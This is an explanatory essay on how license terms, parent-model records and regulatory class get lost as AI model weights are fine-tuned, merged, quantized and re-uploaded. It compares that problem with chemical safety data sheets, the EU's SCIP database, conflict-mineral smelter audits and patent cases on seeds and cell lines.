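# Keeping license terms and regulatory status attached to AI models as they are modified and shared

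## How models are changed and passed on, and what should travel with them

An AI model released for download is a set of files, the largest of which hold its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, change it and upload the result under a new name. Developers usually attach a license, which sometimes lists forbidden uses. They may also include facts that matter to a regulator, such as who trained the model and how much computing power they used. Compliance metadata is a collective name for such records, which show what the law or a license requires of anyone who has the model.

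Most of the trouble arises because the weights work without any of these records. Suppose a developer publishes a model with a license. One person trains it further, a second blends the result with another model, a third compresses the blend to fit on a laptop, and a stranger then runs a file that mentions none of the original conditions. This is usually called license laundering, which means that obligations are lost or replaced, intentionally or not, as a model or dataset moves downstream towards its final users.

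### How one model becomes another

The files store the weights in large tables called tensors, several to each layer of the network. There are five common ways to make a new model from an old one, and they affect these files differently.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, such as legal documents. It produces a complete new set of weight files. The tensors keep their names and shapes while their values change slightly, so a fine-tuned model and its parent look alike to any program that loads them. The license and description are in separate files, and whoever does the fine-tuning decides whether to include them with the new model.

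An adapter gets a similar effect from a small file of weight changes that a program applies on top of the base model. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter might store two thin tables (4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096) whose product is the change. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the original. An adapter does nothing without its base, so the user has to download the base too and has some chance of seeing its terms. Once somebody adds the changes into the base weights and saves the sum, the result is a file like any other fine-tune, and its users lose that chance because they no longer need to download the base.

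Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. At 4 bits, the software typically splits the weights into small blocks, records a scale for each block and rounds every weight to one of 16 levels. A model with seven billion weights takes up about 15 GB, while a 4-bit copy of one such model, Mistral-7B, takes up 4.4 GB, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a report on a tool for tracing where models come from. The copy behaves much like the original, but its stored bytes are different, and often its file format is too.

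Merging combines the weights of two or more models into a single model. The simplest method takes a weighted average of each corresponding number. The parent models are usually fine-tunes of the same base. Merging requires no training, and Arcee AI's free toolkit *mergekit* can do it on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. The result is the size of a single model, and nothing in it marks where one parent's contribution ends.

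In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which transfers behavior but not weights. Bin Adil and Aamir treat it as invisible to any method that inspects weights. Unlike the models in the other four cases, a distilled model is not a derivative in the sense of being made from another model's weights, though a license can still set conditions on it.

### What a recipient would need to know

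The most familiar compliance metadata is the license text and its notices, such as copyright lines, credits and sometimes a sentence that the developer wants displayed. Use restrictions, which forbid particular applications, often appear in the license or in a separate policy it refers to. They cover what people do with the model long after they download it. Regulatory class is the model's category under a law, which can depend on whether its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP) passed a threshold, or on whether an export rule covers it. Origin means who made the model, and which parent models and data they used.

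An accurate copy of a license text stays accurate, but a regulatory class can become outdated. Further training adds compute, legislators change thresholds, and the same model may fall into a class in one country and none in another. Copying a parent model's class to a derivative can therefore be a mistake even where copying its license is right. The record of origin has to grow at each step, since every derivative adds a parent. The other records depend on it, because someone who knows a model's base can look up the base's terms, whereas a license text is of little use without the name of the model it covers.

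### Where the records are kept

A hub is a public site that hosts models for download, and the largest one belongs to the company Hugging Face. Each model there has a repository, which is a folder of files with a web page. The page displays a file named README.md, known as the model card. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the card can open with a block of machine-readable fields. The `license` field takes a standard identifier. For a custom license, the uploader enters `other` and gives the details in `license_name` and `license_link`. The `base_model` field lists the parent model, or several parents for a merge, and `base_model_relation` records whether the model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized copy or a merge. If the uploader leaves out the relation, the site infers it, but the site does not infer the parent. The documentation describes no field for regulatory class, although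 an uploader could add the class as a free-form tag.

All of this is voluntary. Hugging Face tells readers of its online course that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models", and its *Annotated Model Card Template* marks the parent model as optional. The documentation mentions no check on whether an entry is true, and Bin Adil and Aamir describe the parent field as "optional, unverified, and frequently absent". Missing or false entries are corrected only if somebody notices them. In 2024 julien-c, a member of Hugging Face's staff, opened a request titled "Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI" on the page of a quantized copy of Llama 3. The uploader, bartowski, was pleased with the result and promised to include the field in future.

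If a repository includes the full text of a license, it is in a plain text file called LICENSE. Notices are sometimes in a separate file called NOTICE. Both files are stored next to the weights, so a person who downloads only the weight files doesn't get them.

Records can also go inside the weight files. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* describes the layout of the company's own format, safetensors. Each file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header, followed by the header and then the weights. The header lists the name, number type, shape and position of each tensor, and an optional entry, `__metadata__`, can hold any pairs of text strings. The header can be up to 100 MB, which is more than enough for any license, but the format defines no key for a license or a parent model. In the sample header in Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing*, `__metadata__` holds one pair, which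 identifies the software framework as PyTorch.

GGUF, a common format for running quantized models on personal computers, goes further. It is designed to keep everything needed to run a model in a single file, so its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, provides keys for much of what a model card would hold. These include the license, its name and a link to it, as well as numbered entries for all of the model's parents, each with a name, author, version and web address. In principle, this is the best place to store the label, because anyone who copies the file copies the label too.

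The only keys a GGUF file must have, however, are those a program needs to load it: the architecture, the byte alignment and, for quantized models, the version of the quantization format. License and parent keys are only recommended, and software should treat the value of a missing key as unknown. The main license key holds a short identifier, not the license text. Any community may add its own keys, so someone could add one for regulatory class without breaking anything. The specification still has a "TODO" where the metadata for adapters should be. Labels inside the file can also be removed, since the Debian manual for a GGUF editing tool lists an option that deletes any metadata key by name.

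### How many models, and how well documented

Bin Adil and Aamir counted 2.9 million model repositories on Hugging Face in July 2026 and report that more than 60% of models on the site document no parent. The percentage comes from Horwitz and colleagues' 2025 atlas of models, which drew on an earlier hub of about 1.1 million. It includes both models whose parent is missing from the record and models trained from scratch, which have no parent. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, but the hub also hosts many small experiments, so the true share of models with a missing parent record is lower than reported, by an unknown amount.

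License information is also often missing. The analyst firm RedMonk scanned about 2.9 million models in 2026 for *License Distribution on Hugging Face* and found that almost 70% carried no license. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted by downloads instead and found that, in its sample of popular models, 31% of downloads in 2025 went to models with no documented license. The models people use are evidently better labeled than the average upload. A stated license can still be wrong. RedMonk points to models under the permissive Apache license whose makers had trained them using Meta's Llama, and observes that no one can pass on rights they do not have. Several audits have separately measured how often license terms are lost between a parent model and the models derived from it.

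Chains of modified models can be long. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models into family trees. One tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members over five generations. The base model has eighteen direct children, of which thirteen are quantized copies and only two have descendants. The trees include only documented parents, so a branch is missing if its uploader left the parent field blank.

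Derivatives of other derivatives account for a small but not negligible share of downloads. Longpre and colleagues had annotators trace the parents of 2,875 models that together account for about half of all downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. About 7% of downloads went to models with two or more rounds of derivation. That total is approximate, since the shares for individual second-round methods (7% further pretraining, 5% parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which mostly means adapters, and 4% ordinary fine-tuning) add up to more than 7%, presumably because one model can combine several methods. The total is probably higher for the hub as a whole, because the sample includes only each week's 200 most popular models, and longer chains are likely to be more common among less popular ones.

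Users often get a model from a group that specializes in repackaging other people's models. Three such groups, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, had over 22% of recent downloads in the same data. The share of downloads going to quantized models rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Merges were much rarer, at 1.3%.

### One chain, step by step

Suppose a base model A has a license with a naming rule, which requires every derivative's name to start with A's name, and a use restriction, such as a ban on using A or its derivatives for medical diagnosis. Two different developers fine-tune A to make B and C. M is a merge of 60% B and 40% C. A third party then makes and uploads Q, a 4-bit copy of M in GGUF format. The letters are labels for this example, not the models' published names.

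At the first step, much depends on the software. Hugging Face notes that many libraries add metadata to the card on upload, but doesn't list which fields. In a collection of cards on Hugging Face, those from its own training program include a comment telling the uploader, "You should probably proofread and complete it". In the good case, the makers of B and C both take this advice, name A as the parent and enter A's license.

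M is a weighted average, and it is tempting to think of it as a diluted product in which A has shrunk to a fraction. It has not. Write B as A plus some changes b, and C as A plus some changes c. Then

M = 0.6 (A + b) + 0.4 (A + c) = A + 0.6b + 0.4c.

The product still contains all of A, and only the fine-tuners' changes have shrunk. A rule that lapsed once A made up less than a set percentage of the product would therefore have to define what that percentage measures.

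M's card lacks a license and part of M's ancestry. The card-writing code in mergekit, by Goddard (2024), fills in only the parents, some tags and the name of the software library. It writes no license field, even if every parent has one. It lists B and C as parents but not A, which does not take part directly in a plain average, so a reader has to find A through the cards of B and C. The code also omits from the parent field any model that the user loaded from a local folder. One mergekit card on Hugging Face has an empty parent list and no license field, as one would expect if all the parents were local copies. The code's fallback title, "Untitled Model (1)", does not follow the naming rule.

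The tool does better than most at recording a model's origin precisely. It prints the full recipe, including proportions, in the text of the card, and a repository such as mergekit-community's *mergekit-slerp-eundxnq* also has it as a separate 433-byte file alongside about 16 GB of weights. The record in the card may not last, because Arcee AI tells users that they may edit the generated card, rewrite it entirely or use it as it is.

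Q's maker would probably use llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary computers, which includes a converter from Hugging Face repositories to GGUF. The converter copies the license, its name, its link and the parent models from the card into the matching keys of the new file. M's card has no license, so Q's file has none either. The file lists B and C as parents because M's card does, and M itself appears at most as the model's name. If the card is missing, the converter still runs and takes a name from the configuration file or the folder. The code that gathers this metadata does not open LICENSE or NOTICE files. A comment in the code mentions a plan to read an adapter's base model from the adapter's own configuration file, but this has not been implemented.

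Q needs its own card, which gives its uploader one more chance to repair the record. Hugging Face advises uploaders to put quantized copies in a separate repository and link them to the original through the parent field. The card's fields are adequate when someone fills them in. For example, in February 2026 the user MikeRoz uploaded a quantized copy of MiniMax-M2.5 with a card that lists the parent, the relation and the custom license, and links to the license's original text. In the chain above, though, Q's uploader would have to follow M's card to B's card to A's license to know what to write, and nothing stops an uploader who skips these steps.

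### Four ways for an obligation to follow a good

Keeping duties attached to goods as they change hands is an old problem, and there are four methods for doing it: a label that travels with the good, a contract that each holder passes to the next, an entry in a register, and a trace in the good itself. Trade in chemicals, minerals, seeds and export-controlled goods combines these methods in different proportions. The methods fail at different points, as the case of Q shows fairly clearly.

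The model card and the GGUF keys are labels. Labels are easy to add, and any person or program can read them. Copying a file also copies any label inside it, but modifying a model produces a new file, which carries the label only if the tool or the user writes it again. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a label or the file it describes, but it covers only that exact file, so it does not cover M or Q, which are new files.

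A contract applies regardless of what the file contains. It usually relies on a flow-down clause, which obliges each recipient to impose the same terms on the next. A's developer can bind B's maker, who can then bind M's maker. This works only if everyone in between passes the terms on. If M's maker publishes without terms, Q's uploader has not agreed to any, and A's developer can act against the uploader only through a right that also binds people outside the contract, such as copyright.

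A register keeps the record in one place, under the control of whoever maintains the list, so no uploader can lose it. However, the link between the good and its entry has to survive. Nothing that happens to B, M or Q affects the entry for A, because the entry is kept apart from the models. For the same reason, the entry doesn't help a user of Q unless Q carries an identifier that leads back to A or someone has registered Q too.

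The trace is the only one of the four that needs no cooperation from the people in the chain. By the arithmetic above, A's numbers are still in M, and in Q up to rounding, and researchers can often identify a model's parents by comparing weights. But someone needs a reason to look and a copy of A for comparison. The comparison also only identifies A, so whoever finds it in Q still has to look up what A's developer asked for.

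## Chemicals and minerals: duties that follow a substance into a product

Someone who buys a drum of solvent or a plastic handle cannot tell from the item itself what the law requires people to know about it, and someone who downloads a repackaged model has much the same problem. European chemicals law deals with this mainly by requiring each supplier to inform the next. Title IV of REACH, the EU's main chemicals law (*Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2006), sets out one duty for chemicals sold as chemicals, such as solvents and paints, and a lighter one for objects made from them.

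### How a safety data sheet travels

A safety data sheet describes a chemical's composition, hazards, safe handling and disposal under sixteen fixed headings. The amended text in REACHOnline's *Article 31* requires suppliers to provide one if the product meets the EU's criteria for a hazardous chemical. It also requires one for substances that persist in the environment and build up in living things, and for substances officially listed as being of very high concern.

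Suppose a manufacturer sells a hazardous solvent to a paint maker, whose paint, also hazardous, reaches a furniture factory through a distributor.

1. The solvent manufacturer writes the first sheet. HSA's *Safety Data Sheets*, guidance from Ireland's workplace safety regulator, gives this job to the first supplier on the EU market, which can also be an importer.
2. The manufacturer gives the sheet to the paint maker free of charge, no later than the first delivery.
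3. The paint maker writes a new sheet for the paint, using the sheets for its ingredients. Forwarding the solvent's sheet would not be enough, because the paint is a different product with its own hazards.
4. The distributor passes the paint's sheet to the factory. Under the Irish guidance, every supplier is responsible for what the sheet says, including one that did not write it.
5. The factory gives its workers access to the sheet. Consumers don't normally get one. As OSHwiki, an encyclopedia from the EU's workplace safety agency, explains, they rely on labels and package inserts.

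At the third step, whoever mixes the substances must work out which rules apply to the mixture. People who merge AI models have no such duty. REACH also covers some mixtures that don't meet the hazard criteria. If a hazardous substance makes up at least 1% of such a mixture by weight, a professional customer can request a safety data sheet. The threshold is lower for some substances.

If a supplier learns of a new hazard after delivery, or the authorities restrict the substance, the supplier must revise the sheet without delay and send it to everyone it supplied in the previous twelve months. A chemicals supplier can do this because it knows from its invoices who its customers are.

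Many safety data sheets are still faulty. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) coordinates joint projects in which national inspectors check the same duties. In 2023, inspectors from 28 countries examined more than 2,500 sheets and found that 35% did not comply. Some had poor information and others were in an outdated format. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/878* (European Commission, 2020) had changed the rules for compiling sheets, so part of the 35% reflects slow updating rather than wrong information about hazards. However, the figure leaves out deliveries that came without a sheet.

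### Finished goods and the 0.1% rule

Safety data sheets cover a chemical only until it becomes part of an object. REACH calls an object an "article" if its shape, surface or design matters more to its function than its chemical composition does, as with a chair or a screw. REACHOnline's *Article 33* requires the supplier of an article containing more than 0.1% by weight of a substance of very high concern to tell the recipient enough to use the article safely, including at least the substance's name. Businesses get this information automatically, while consumers have to ask for it and the supplier then has 45 days to answer.

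These substances are on ECHA's Candidate List, which has about 250 entries. Most are listed because they cause cancer, damage fertility, persist in the environment or do comparably serious harm. ECHA usually adds to the list twice a year, so a supplier can gain a duty to disclose even though the article hasn't changed.

A supplier owes only the information "available to the supplier", so a company whose own suppliers told it nothing has little to pass on. INERIS's *Guidance for suppliers of articles* therefore covers ways to check what suppliers report, including chemical analysis, which can detect a substance in a product even if every document about it has been lost.

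For years, EU countries disagreed about what the 0.1% was a percentage of. According to a British government notice, *European Court of Justice ruling on SVHCs in articles*, some measured it against each component and others against the complete product. The choice can determine whether a product exceeds the threshold. For example, a 15 kg bicycle might have two 100 g rubber grips, each containing 2 g of a plasticizer on the Candidate List, with none in the rest of the bicycle.

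Counted by component: 2 g / 100 g = 2%, which is twenty times the threshold.

Counted by product: 4 g / 15,000 g = 0.027%, which is well below it.

The seller has to name the plasticizer on the first count but not on the second, although the grips are the same. If they were on a 3 kg scooter, the plasticizer's share would be 4 g / 3,000 g, or 0.13%, and the seller would have to disclose it on the second count too. Counting by product thus makes disclosure depend on the weight of the other parts. Reed Smith (2015), a law firm, told its clients that products under the limit do in practice contain components that exceed it.

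The dispute reached the Court of Justice as case C-106/14. Two French trade federations, one for general retailers and one for home improvement stores, had challenged their government, which counted by component. *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* (Kokott, 2015) advised the court to count by component too, as long as the component keeps its own shape, surface or design. The judges agreed in September 2015, ruling that an object that is an article before assembly is still an article afterwards (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release, *Articles incorporated as components of a complex product must be notified*, 2015).

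The court divided responsibility differently for a second duty, notifying ECHA when the total amount of a listed substance exceeds one tonne a year. A manufacturer must notify only for the articles it makes itself, because the makers of bought-in parts have their own duty. An importer must notify for every component in the product, since nobody earlier in the chain is subject to EU law. Importers may find it hard to get this information from factories abroad, but in the court's view that doesn't release them from the duty. The duty to inform customers under Article 33 applies to every supplier.

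The ruling helps only while the parts remain distinct. Suppose a recycler shreds the two old grips with 5 kg of clean rubber and molds a mat from the mixture. The mat still contains all 4 g of the plasticizer, but that is only 0.077% of a single 5.2 kg object, so whoever sells it has no duty under Article 33.

Compliance with Article 33 is much worse than with the rules on safety data sheets. In a pilot project that ECHA reported in 2019, inspectors in 15 countries checked about 680 articles from about 400 companies. Around 12% of the articles contained a listed substance above the limit, and nearly nine in ten of the suppliers of those articles had not passed on enough information. The inspectors concentrated on product types likely to contain such substances, so the 12% does not describe the market as a whole. The nine-in-ten figure is based on fewer than a hundred articles, but it still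 strongly suggests widespread neglect. One likely reason is that many of these suppliers are importers and shops with no chemists on staff, whereas safety data sheets usually come from chemical companies.

### SCIP, a register that may not last

The EU has also put these disclosures into a public database called SCIP ("Substances of Concern In articles as such or in complex objects (Products)"), which ECHA runs under EU waste law. It is meant to tell recyclers, among others, what is in the things they take apart. According to ZVEI (2020), a German electrical industry association, suppliers have had to notify ECHA since 5 January 2021 of articles that exceed the 0.1% limit. Businesses that sell only to consumers are exempt. A company further down the chain can refer to its supplier's entry instead of entering everything again.

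SCIP had more than 16.8 million registered articles in February 2026, according to the campaign group HEJSupport (2026), which argued from this that many materials on the market are unsuitable for recovery. The figure doesn't fully support that conclusion, because several companies can register the same part and an entry doesn't show how many units are in use.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, published on 10 December 2025, would nevertheless abolish the SCIP database. The European Parliament's *Simplification of some requirements and reduction of administrative burden* summarizes the reasons: few people use SCIP, it duplicates duties under REACH, and the Commission wants to replace it with new labels and digital product passports (online records reached through a code on the product). The Commission's *Questions and answers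 on the environmental simplification package* estimates that businesses would save at least €225 million a year.

Critics mostly object to the timing. HEJSupport's *Dismantling the SCIP database risks weakening protections for consumers and workers* reports that Christophe Clergeau, a French member of the European Parliament, warned of a gap between the end of SCIP and the arrival of its replacements. The European Committee of the Regions (2026), which represents local and regional governments, wants no repeal until product passports work across the EU and offer at least the same traceability. FEAD (2026), the association of private waste companies, represents the database's intended users. It accepts that SCIP is little used and that many suppliers don't comply, but it wants to keep the duty until something better works.

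By the autumn of 2026, the Council, which represents national governments, and Parliament's lead negotiator both backed the repeal, though a number of other members of Parliament opposed it, according to HEJSupport's *Is the EU About to Lose Its Only Chemicals-in-Products Transparency Database?* The European Outdoor Group's *Council updated negotiating stance on proposals under Environmental Omnibus* reports that the Council announced its position on the wider package on 24 June. In mid-October, BILL's *Simplification of some requirements and reduction of administrative burden* (2026), an automated tracker that warns of possible errors, listed the proposal as under negotiation between Parliament and Council. Any agreement would still need formal adoption, so suppliers have to keep notifying for now. ESG Post's *EU Council backs regulatory shake-up to slash environmental red tape* reports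 that EU leaders want to conclude all ten of their simplification packages by the end of 2027.

The way recyclers receive products helps explain SCIP's low use. They get bales of crushed plastic or containers of mixed appliances, and the law does not require a product to carry its SCIP number. A worker holding a cracked plastic housing therefore has no quick way to find the matching entry among millions. A code on the product would help until the product is shredded.

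### Why mineral rules work at the smelter

Metals from different sources are often mixed before anyone makes a product from them, which makes their origin hard to trace. In the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, armed groups have long made money by controlling mines and taxing trade routes. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform law of 2010, tries to reduce that income through disclosure requirements. They cover tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, and apply to companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator.

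Under the SEC's 2012 rule, a company first asks whether any of the four metals is necessary to the function or production of a product it makes. If so, it makes a reasonable inquiry into whether the metal came from the Congo or one of nine neighboring countries. If the company has reason to believe that the metal came from one of these countries and isn't from scrap, it has to investigate further and file a report describing its checks, the facilities that processed the minerals, and the country of origin if known. The SEC declined to set a minimum quantity like the 0.1% threshold, so in principle a thin layer of gold on one connector is enough to bring a product under the rule.

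Tracing metal back to a mine is difficult because a smelter melts ore from many mines together. If it buys ten tonnes of tin ore from each of five mines, each bar it sells may contain tin from all five, so no label could honestly name a single mine. Germany's geological survey has a method that identifies where ore came from by its pattern of minerals and trace elements, but smelting destroys that pattern.

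This makes the smelter the last business that can know where the metal came from. Smelting is also the narrowest part of the supply chain, with only a few hundred smelters and refiners between thousands of mines and thousands of manufacturers. A phone maker may be many transactions away from a mine and not know who ran it, but it has a reasonable chance of finding out which smelters supplied its metal.

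The Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body, runs the best-known program for auditing smelters. Its auditors visit a smelter, examine documents on where incoming ore came from, and compare purchases with stocks and output to check for undeclared material. The initiative publishes a list of smelters that pass. Manufacturers send their suppliers a standard spreadsheet for naming smelters, the suppliers send it to their own suppliers, and the answers come back up the chain. The manufacturer then compares the names with the list. One audit can serve hundreds of customers, and none of them has to trace its metal to a mine.

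The auditors still depend on labels from earlier in the chain. In Central Africa, workers seal bags of ore and attach numbered tags at or near the mine. In *The ITSCI Laundromat* (2022), the campaign group Global Witness accused the largest tagging scheme of letting smuggled and conflict-linked ore into the legal trade with valid tags. The scheme rejected the accusations. If tags are for sale, a smelter's paperwork can be complete but wrong, and no later test of the metal would reveal the error.

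The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has tracked the results through random samples of company filings. In 2014, the first year, 1,321 companies filed. The GAO estimated that 94% had investigated the source of their minerals beyond the initial inquiry, but 67% could not determine whether the minerals came from the Congo or its neighbors. None could tell whether its minerals had financed or benefited armed groups. Companies told the GAO they had trouble getting information from suppliers.

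Later filings were somewhat better. The share of companies that reached a conclusion about origin from their initial inquiry rose from an estimated 30% in 2014 to 49% in 2015, but only to 53% by 2017. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 67% because they cover the first stage of checking, and they count any definite answer, including a finding that the minerals came from elsewhere. Companies seem to have learned quickly what to ask and whom to ask, but the small gain after 2015 suggests that they couldn't get some of the missing information at a reasonable cost. Pressure on companies also eased in 2017, when SEC staff said they would not recommend action against those that skipped the fuller investigation.

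Tracing minerals to their origin was meant to improve peace and security in the eastern Congo, but the GAO concluded in 2024 that neither had improved with the disclosure rule. The war there has many causes, so smelter audits could trace metal quite well without stopping it.

### Five models of custody

Other trades, such as palm oil, timber and recycled plastic, also mix goods. ISO 22095, an international standard published in 2020, gives them a common vocabulary. It defines five chain-of-custody models, each a set of rules for what a seller may claim about a good after it has been handled and mixed. The table applies each model to a refiner that buys 60 tonnes of certified metal and 40 tonnes of uncertified metal, ignoring processing losses.

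| Model | What the refiner may mix | What it may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | Nothing from different sources | A given batch came from one named mine |
| Segregated | Metal from different certified sources | 60 tonnes came from certified mines, without saying which |
| Controlled blending | Certified and uncertified metal in a known proportion | All 100 tonnes are 60% certified |
| Mass balance | Certified and uncertified metal, with accounts of both | Claims that add up to 60 tonnes, which it may assign to particular customers |
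| Book and claim | Anything, because the claim is separate from the metal | Certificates for 60 tonnes, which it can sell to people who never receive the metal |

Claims further down the table give buyers less information about the physical good they receive. Under mass balance, a customer who pays for certified metal may get a bar that contains hardly any, but the refiner cannot sell more certified metal in total than it bought. Smelter audits are closest to the segregated model. A smelter passes only if all of its ore meets the standard, so its customers know that the metal is acceptable without knowing which mine it came from.

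The first two models have fairly direct equivalents for weights. An exact copy of a model, verified by a checksum, is identity preserved. A merge whose parents all have the same license resembles segregated metal, since its maker can state the terms without working out which parent contributed what. Mass balance and book and claim fit poorly because both depend on a limited quantity. The refiner's 60 tonnes support only 60 tonnes of claims, whereas one licensed download of a model can support a million copies, and a year-end total would not reveal that anything was wrong.

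### What carries over to weights

Counting by component carries over well to AI. Many AI products contain several models, for example one that transcribes speech and another that writes the answer, and each is a separate file with its own terms. Under a rule like the one in C-106/14, the product's maker would owe disclosure for each model, however small its share of the product. The same applies to an adapter shipped with its base model. Merging is more like smelting because no parent survives as a separate part, but a rule could still count by parent, so that special terms on any ancestor would need attention. That would prevent the result in the rubber mat example, where enough clean material removed the duty.

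A percentage threshold is harder to apply to AI models. A chemist can measure how much plasticizer a grip contains, and two laboratories should get about the same answer. No comparable measurement exists for a parent model's contribution to a merged model, which may take only 10% of its weights from one parent but get its most valuable skill from that parent. The compute thresholds that some laws apply to modified models measure the computation used to modify them, not the parent's contribution.

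Model distribution is also concentrated. Most public sharing goes through Hugging Face and a handful of repackaging groups, and a few programs do most of the merging and conversion. One check at any of these points would serve many users, as a smelter audit does. If the programs copied license and parent-model records by default, or Hugging Face refused uploads without them, a large share of derivatives would be labeled without any effort from their makers.

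The comparison is limited because model hubs are easier to avoid than smelters. Ore has to go through a smelter to become useful, and there are few smelters because they are expensive. People use hubs because they are free and convenient, but anyone with a laptop can quantize a model at home and share it by other means. A hub that imposed heavy duties could lose the uploaders it most needed to reach. This is a reason to use checks that take an honest uploader only a few seconds, though they shouldn't be expected to stop a dishonest one.

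Both systems also depend on traders knowing each other. A paint maker can ask its solvent supplier for a missing sheet, and the supplier can send a correction to everyone who bought from it in the past year. A developer that publishes weights for anonymous download has no list of recipients to contact. Requiring an account and an accepted license before download would create a list of direct recipients, but it would not include people who get a quantized copy from someone else's page.

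The last difference is how products cross borders. When a toy from outside the EU arrives at a European port, an identifiable importer is legally responsible for it, and customs officers can hold the shipment while they ask for documents. This is why the EU's conflict minerals law puts its main duties on importers of ore and metal. When a person in Lyon downloads a merged model from a server in Virginia, there is no importer, and the file arrives within minutes, before any official could ask what it contains.

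## Patented seeds and research materials: terms on goods that reproduce

Anyone who downloads an AI model can make more copies at almost no cost, which isn't possible with a drum of solvent or a bar of tin. The most similar physical goods are living ones that reproduce, such as seeds and cell cultures. Their suppliers have tried to control later generations with patents, which bind people who never signed anything, and with contracts that restrict what each recipient may pass on.

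### When a sale ends the patent owner's control

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention. The owner's power over an individual item normally ends with its first authorized sale, a rule known as patent exhaustion. Someone who buys a patented blender may use it, lend it or resell it, and the next buyer may do the same.

The rule applies even when the first buyer has agreed to restrictions, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Impression Products v. Lexmark International* (2017) shows. Lexmark sold toner cartridges at about 20% off to customers who signed a contract to use each one only once and not to give the empty cartridge to anyone but Lexmark. The cartridges had a microchip to prevent reuse, but other companies acquired the empties, bypassed the chip, and refilled and resold the cartridges. Because these companies had signed no contract with Lexmark, it sued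 them for patent infringement.

The court ruled against Lexmark, holding that its patent rights in a cartridge ended when it sold the cartridge. The restrictions might still be enforceable as a contract, but the contract was with the original customers. The court based the rule on an old common-law objection to limits on resale. SCOTUSblog, a news site about the court, quotes the opinion's statement that an item in commerce "should not be shaded by a legal cloud on title". The court applied the same rule to cartridges sold abroad, although Justice Ginsburg dissented on that point.

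A patent owner who licenses a company to make or sell an invention, by contrast, gives up only part of its rights and can sue for infringement if the company goes beyond the license. Developers who publish models usually license them too, so they could sue on the same basis if they hold a right that can be licensed.

### Soybeans from a grain elevator

Monsanto's Roundup Ready soybeans survive glyphosate, a common weedkiller. The trait passes to the next generation, so one seed can produce dozens of beans that each grow into another resistant plant. Growers who bought the seed accepted a license to plant it for one season only. They could eat the crop or sell it as a commodity, but they couldn't save beans for replanting or supply them to anyone else to plant.

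Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, followed these terms for his first crop each year. He also planted a riskier late-season crop, for which he didn't want to pay Monsanto's premium. For that crop, he bought soybeans from a grain elevator, a business that buys local harvests and sells them for food and feed. He planted them and sprayed the field with glyphosate. Many of the plants survived, because most local farmers grew Roundup Ready soybeans. Bowman saved their beans to plant the following year and continued this way for eight harvests, sometimes adding more beans from the elevator. Monsanto sued, and a trial court awarded it $84,456.

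Bowman's defense was patent exhaustion. He argued that Monsanto's rights in the beans had ended because local farmers had been free to sell them to the elevator, so he could use them as he liked. He added that planting is the normal way to use a seed.

In *Bowman v. Monsanto Co.* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. It held that exhaustion covers only the particular article sold. Bowman could have resold the beans, eaten them or fed them to his animals, but the sale did not entitle him to make new copies of the invention by growing a crop. If it had, a competitor could buy one batch of seed and multiply it forever, and the patent would be worth little after the first sale. The court also noted that Bowman's argument would give a patent owner less control over saved seed than the holder of a plant variety certificate, a weaker form of protection under US law that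 lets farmers save seed.

Bowman also argued that soybeans sprout naturally, so the beans had done the copying. The court called this the "blame-the-bean defense" and replied that he had chosen the beans, planted them, killed the plants without the trait and saved seed from the rest. Exhaustion wouldn't have let him grow new beans from seed bought directly from Monsanto either, but that seed came with a license to grow one crop, while the elevator's beans came with no license.

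The court limited its ruling to the facts before it, leaving open cases in which an article copies itself outside the buyer's control or in which copying is a necessary but incidental step in using it. For the second kind of case, it cited a copyright provision that lets the owner of a computer program copy or adapt it where this is essential to using it. Loading a model into memory seems to fit that description, and perhaps quantizing it to run on one's own laptop does too. Uploading the quantized copy for strangers looks much more like what Bowman did over eight harvests.

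Bowman had not agreed to any terms on the beans he bought from the grain elevator. They were an unlabeled mix from many farms, yet Monsanto's rights still applied to the crop he grew from them. He could easily test for the trait by spraying the plants with glyphosate. The person who uploads Q, the quantized merge in the earlier example, has similarly taken an unlabeled file from a stranger and copied it. But Monsanto had a patent on the trait itself. The developer of base model A would need a comparable right in A's weights, and whether copyright provides one is unsettled. Without such a right, the developer, like Lexmark, can enforce its terms only against people who accepted them.

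### Who owns the descendants of a cell line

Research laboratories often share cells, viruses and DNA. By the early 1990s, negotiating a separate contract for each transfer was causing long delays, so the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and university representatives drew up a standard contract, the *Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement* (1995). An organization signs it once, and a short letter then covers each transfer. Its definitions determine who owns what the recipient grows or makes from the material.

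| Term | What it covers | Who owns it | What the recipient may pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original material | What the provider sends, such as a cell line | Provider | None; requests go to the provider |
| Progeny | Unmodified descendants, such as cells grown from those cells | Provider | None; requests go to the provider |
| Unmodified derivatives | An unmodified working part of the original or a product it expresses, such as a protein made from supplied DNA | Provider | None; requests go to the provider |
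| Modifications | Anything the recipient creates that contains the material | Recipient, except for the material inside | To nonprofits for research and teaching, on terms that protect the provider at least as well; commercial purposes need the provider's written consent |
| Other substances | Things made by using the material that fit none of the other definitions | Recipient | All, without restriction |

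The agreement uses "material" to mean the original, its progeny and its unmodified derivatives. The provider's ownership extends only to what physically contains the material. If a researcher uses supplied cells to develop a dye that contains nothing from the cells, the dye belongs to the researcher's organization. NIH explained that the agreement gives providers no "reach-through" rights, meaning property rights in products that a recipient develops using the material.

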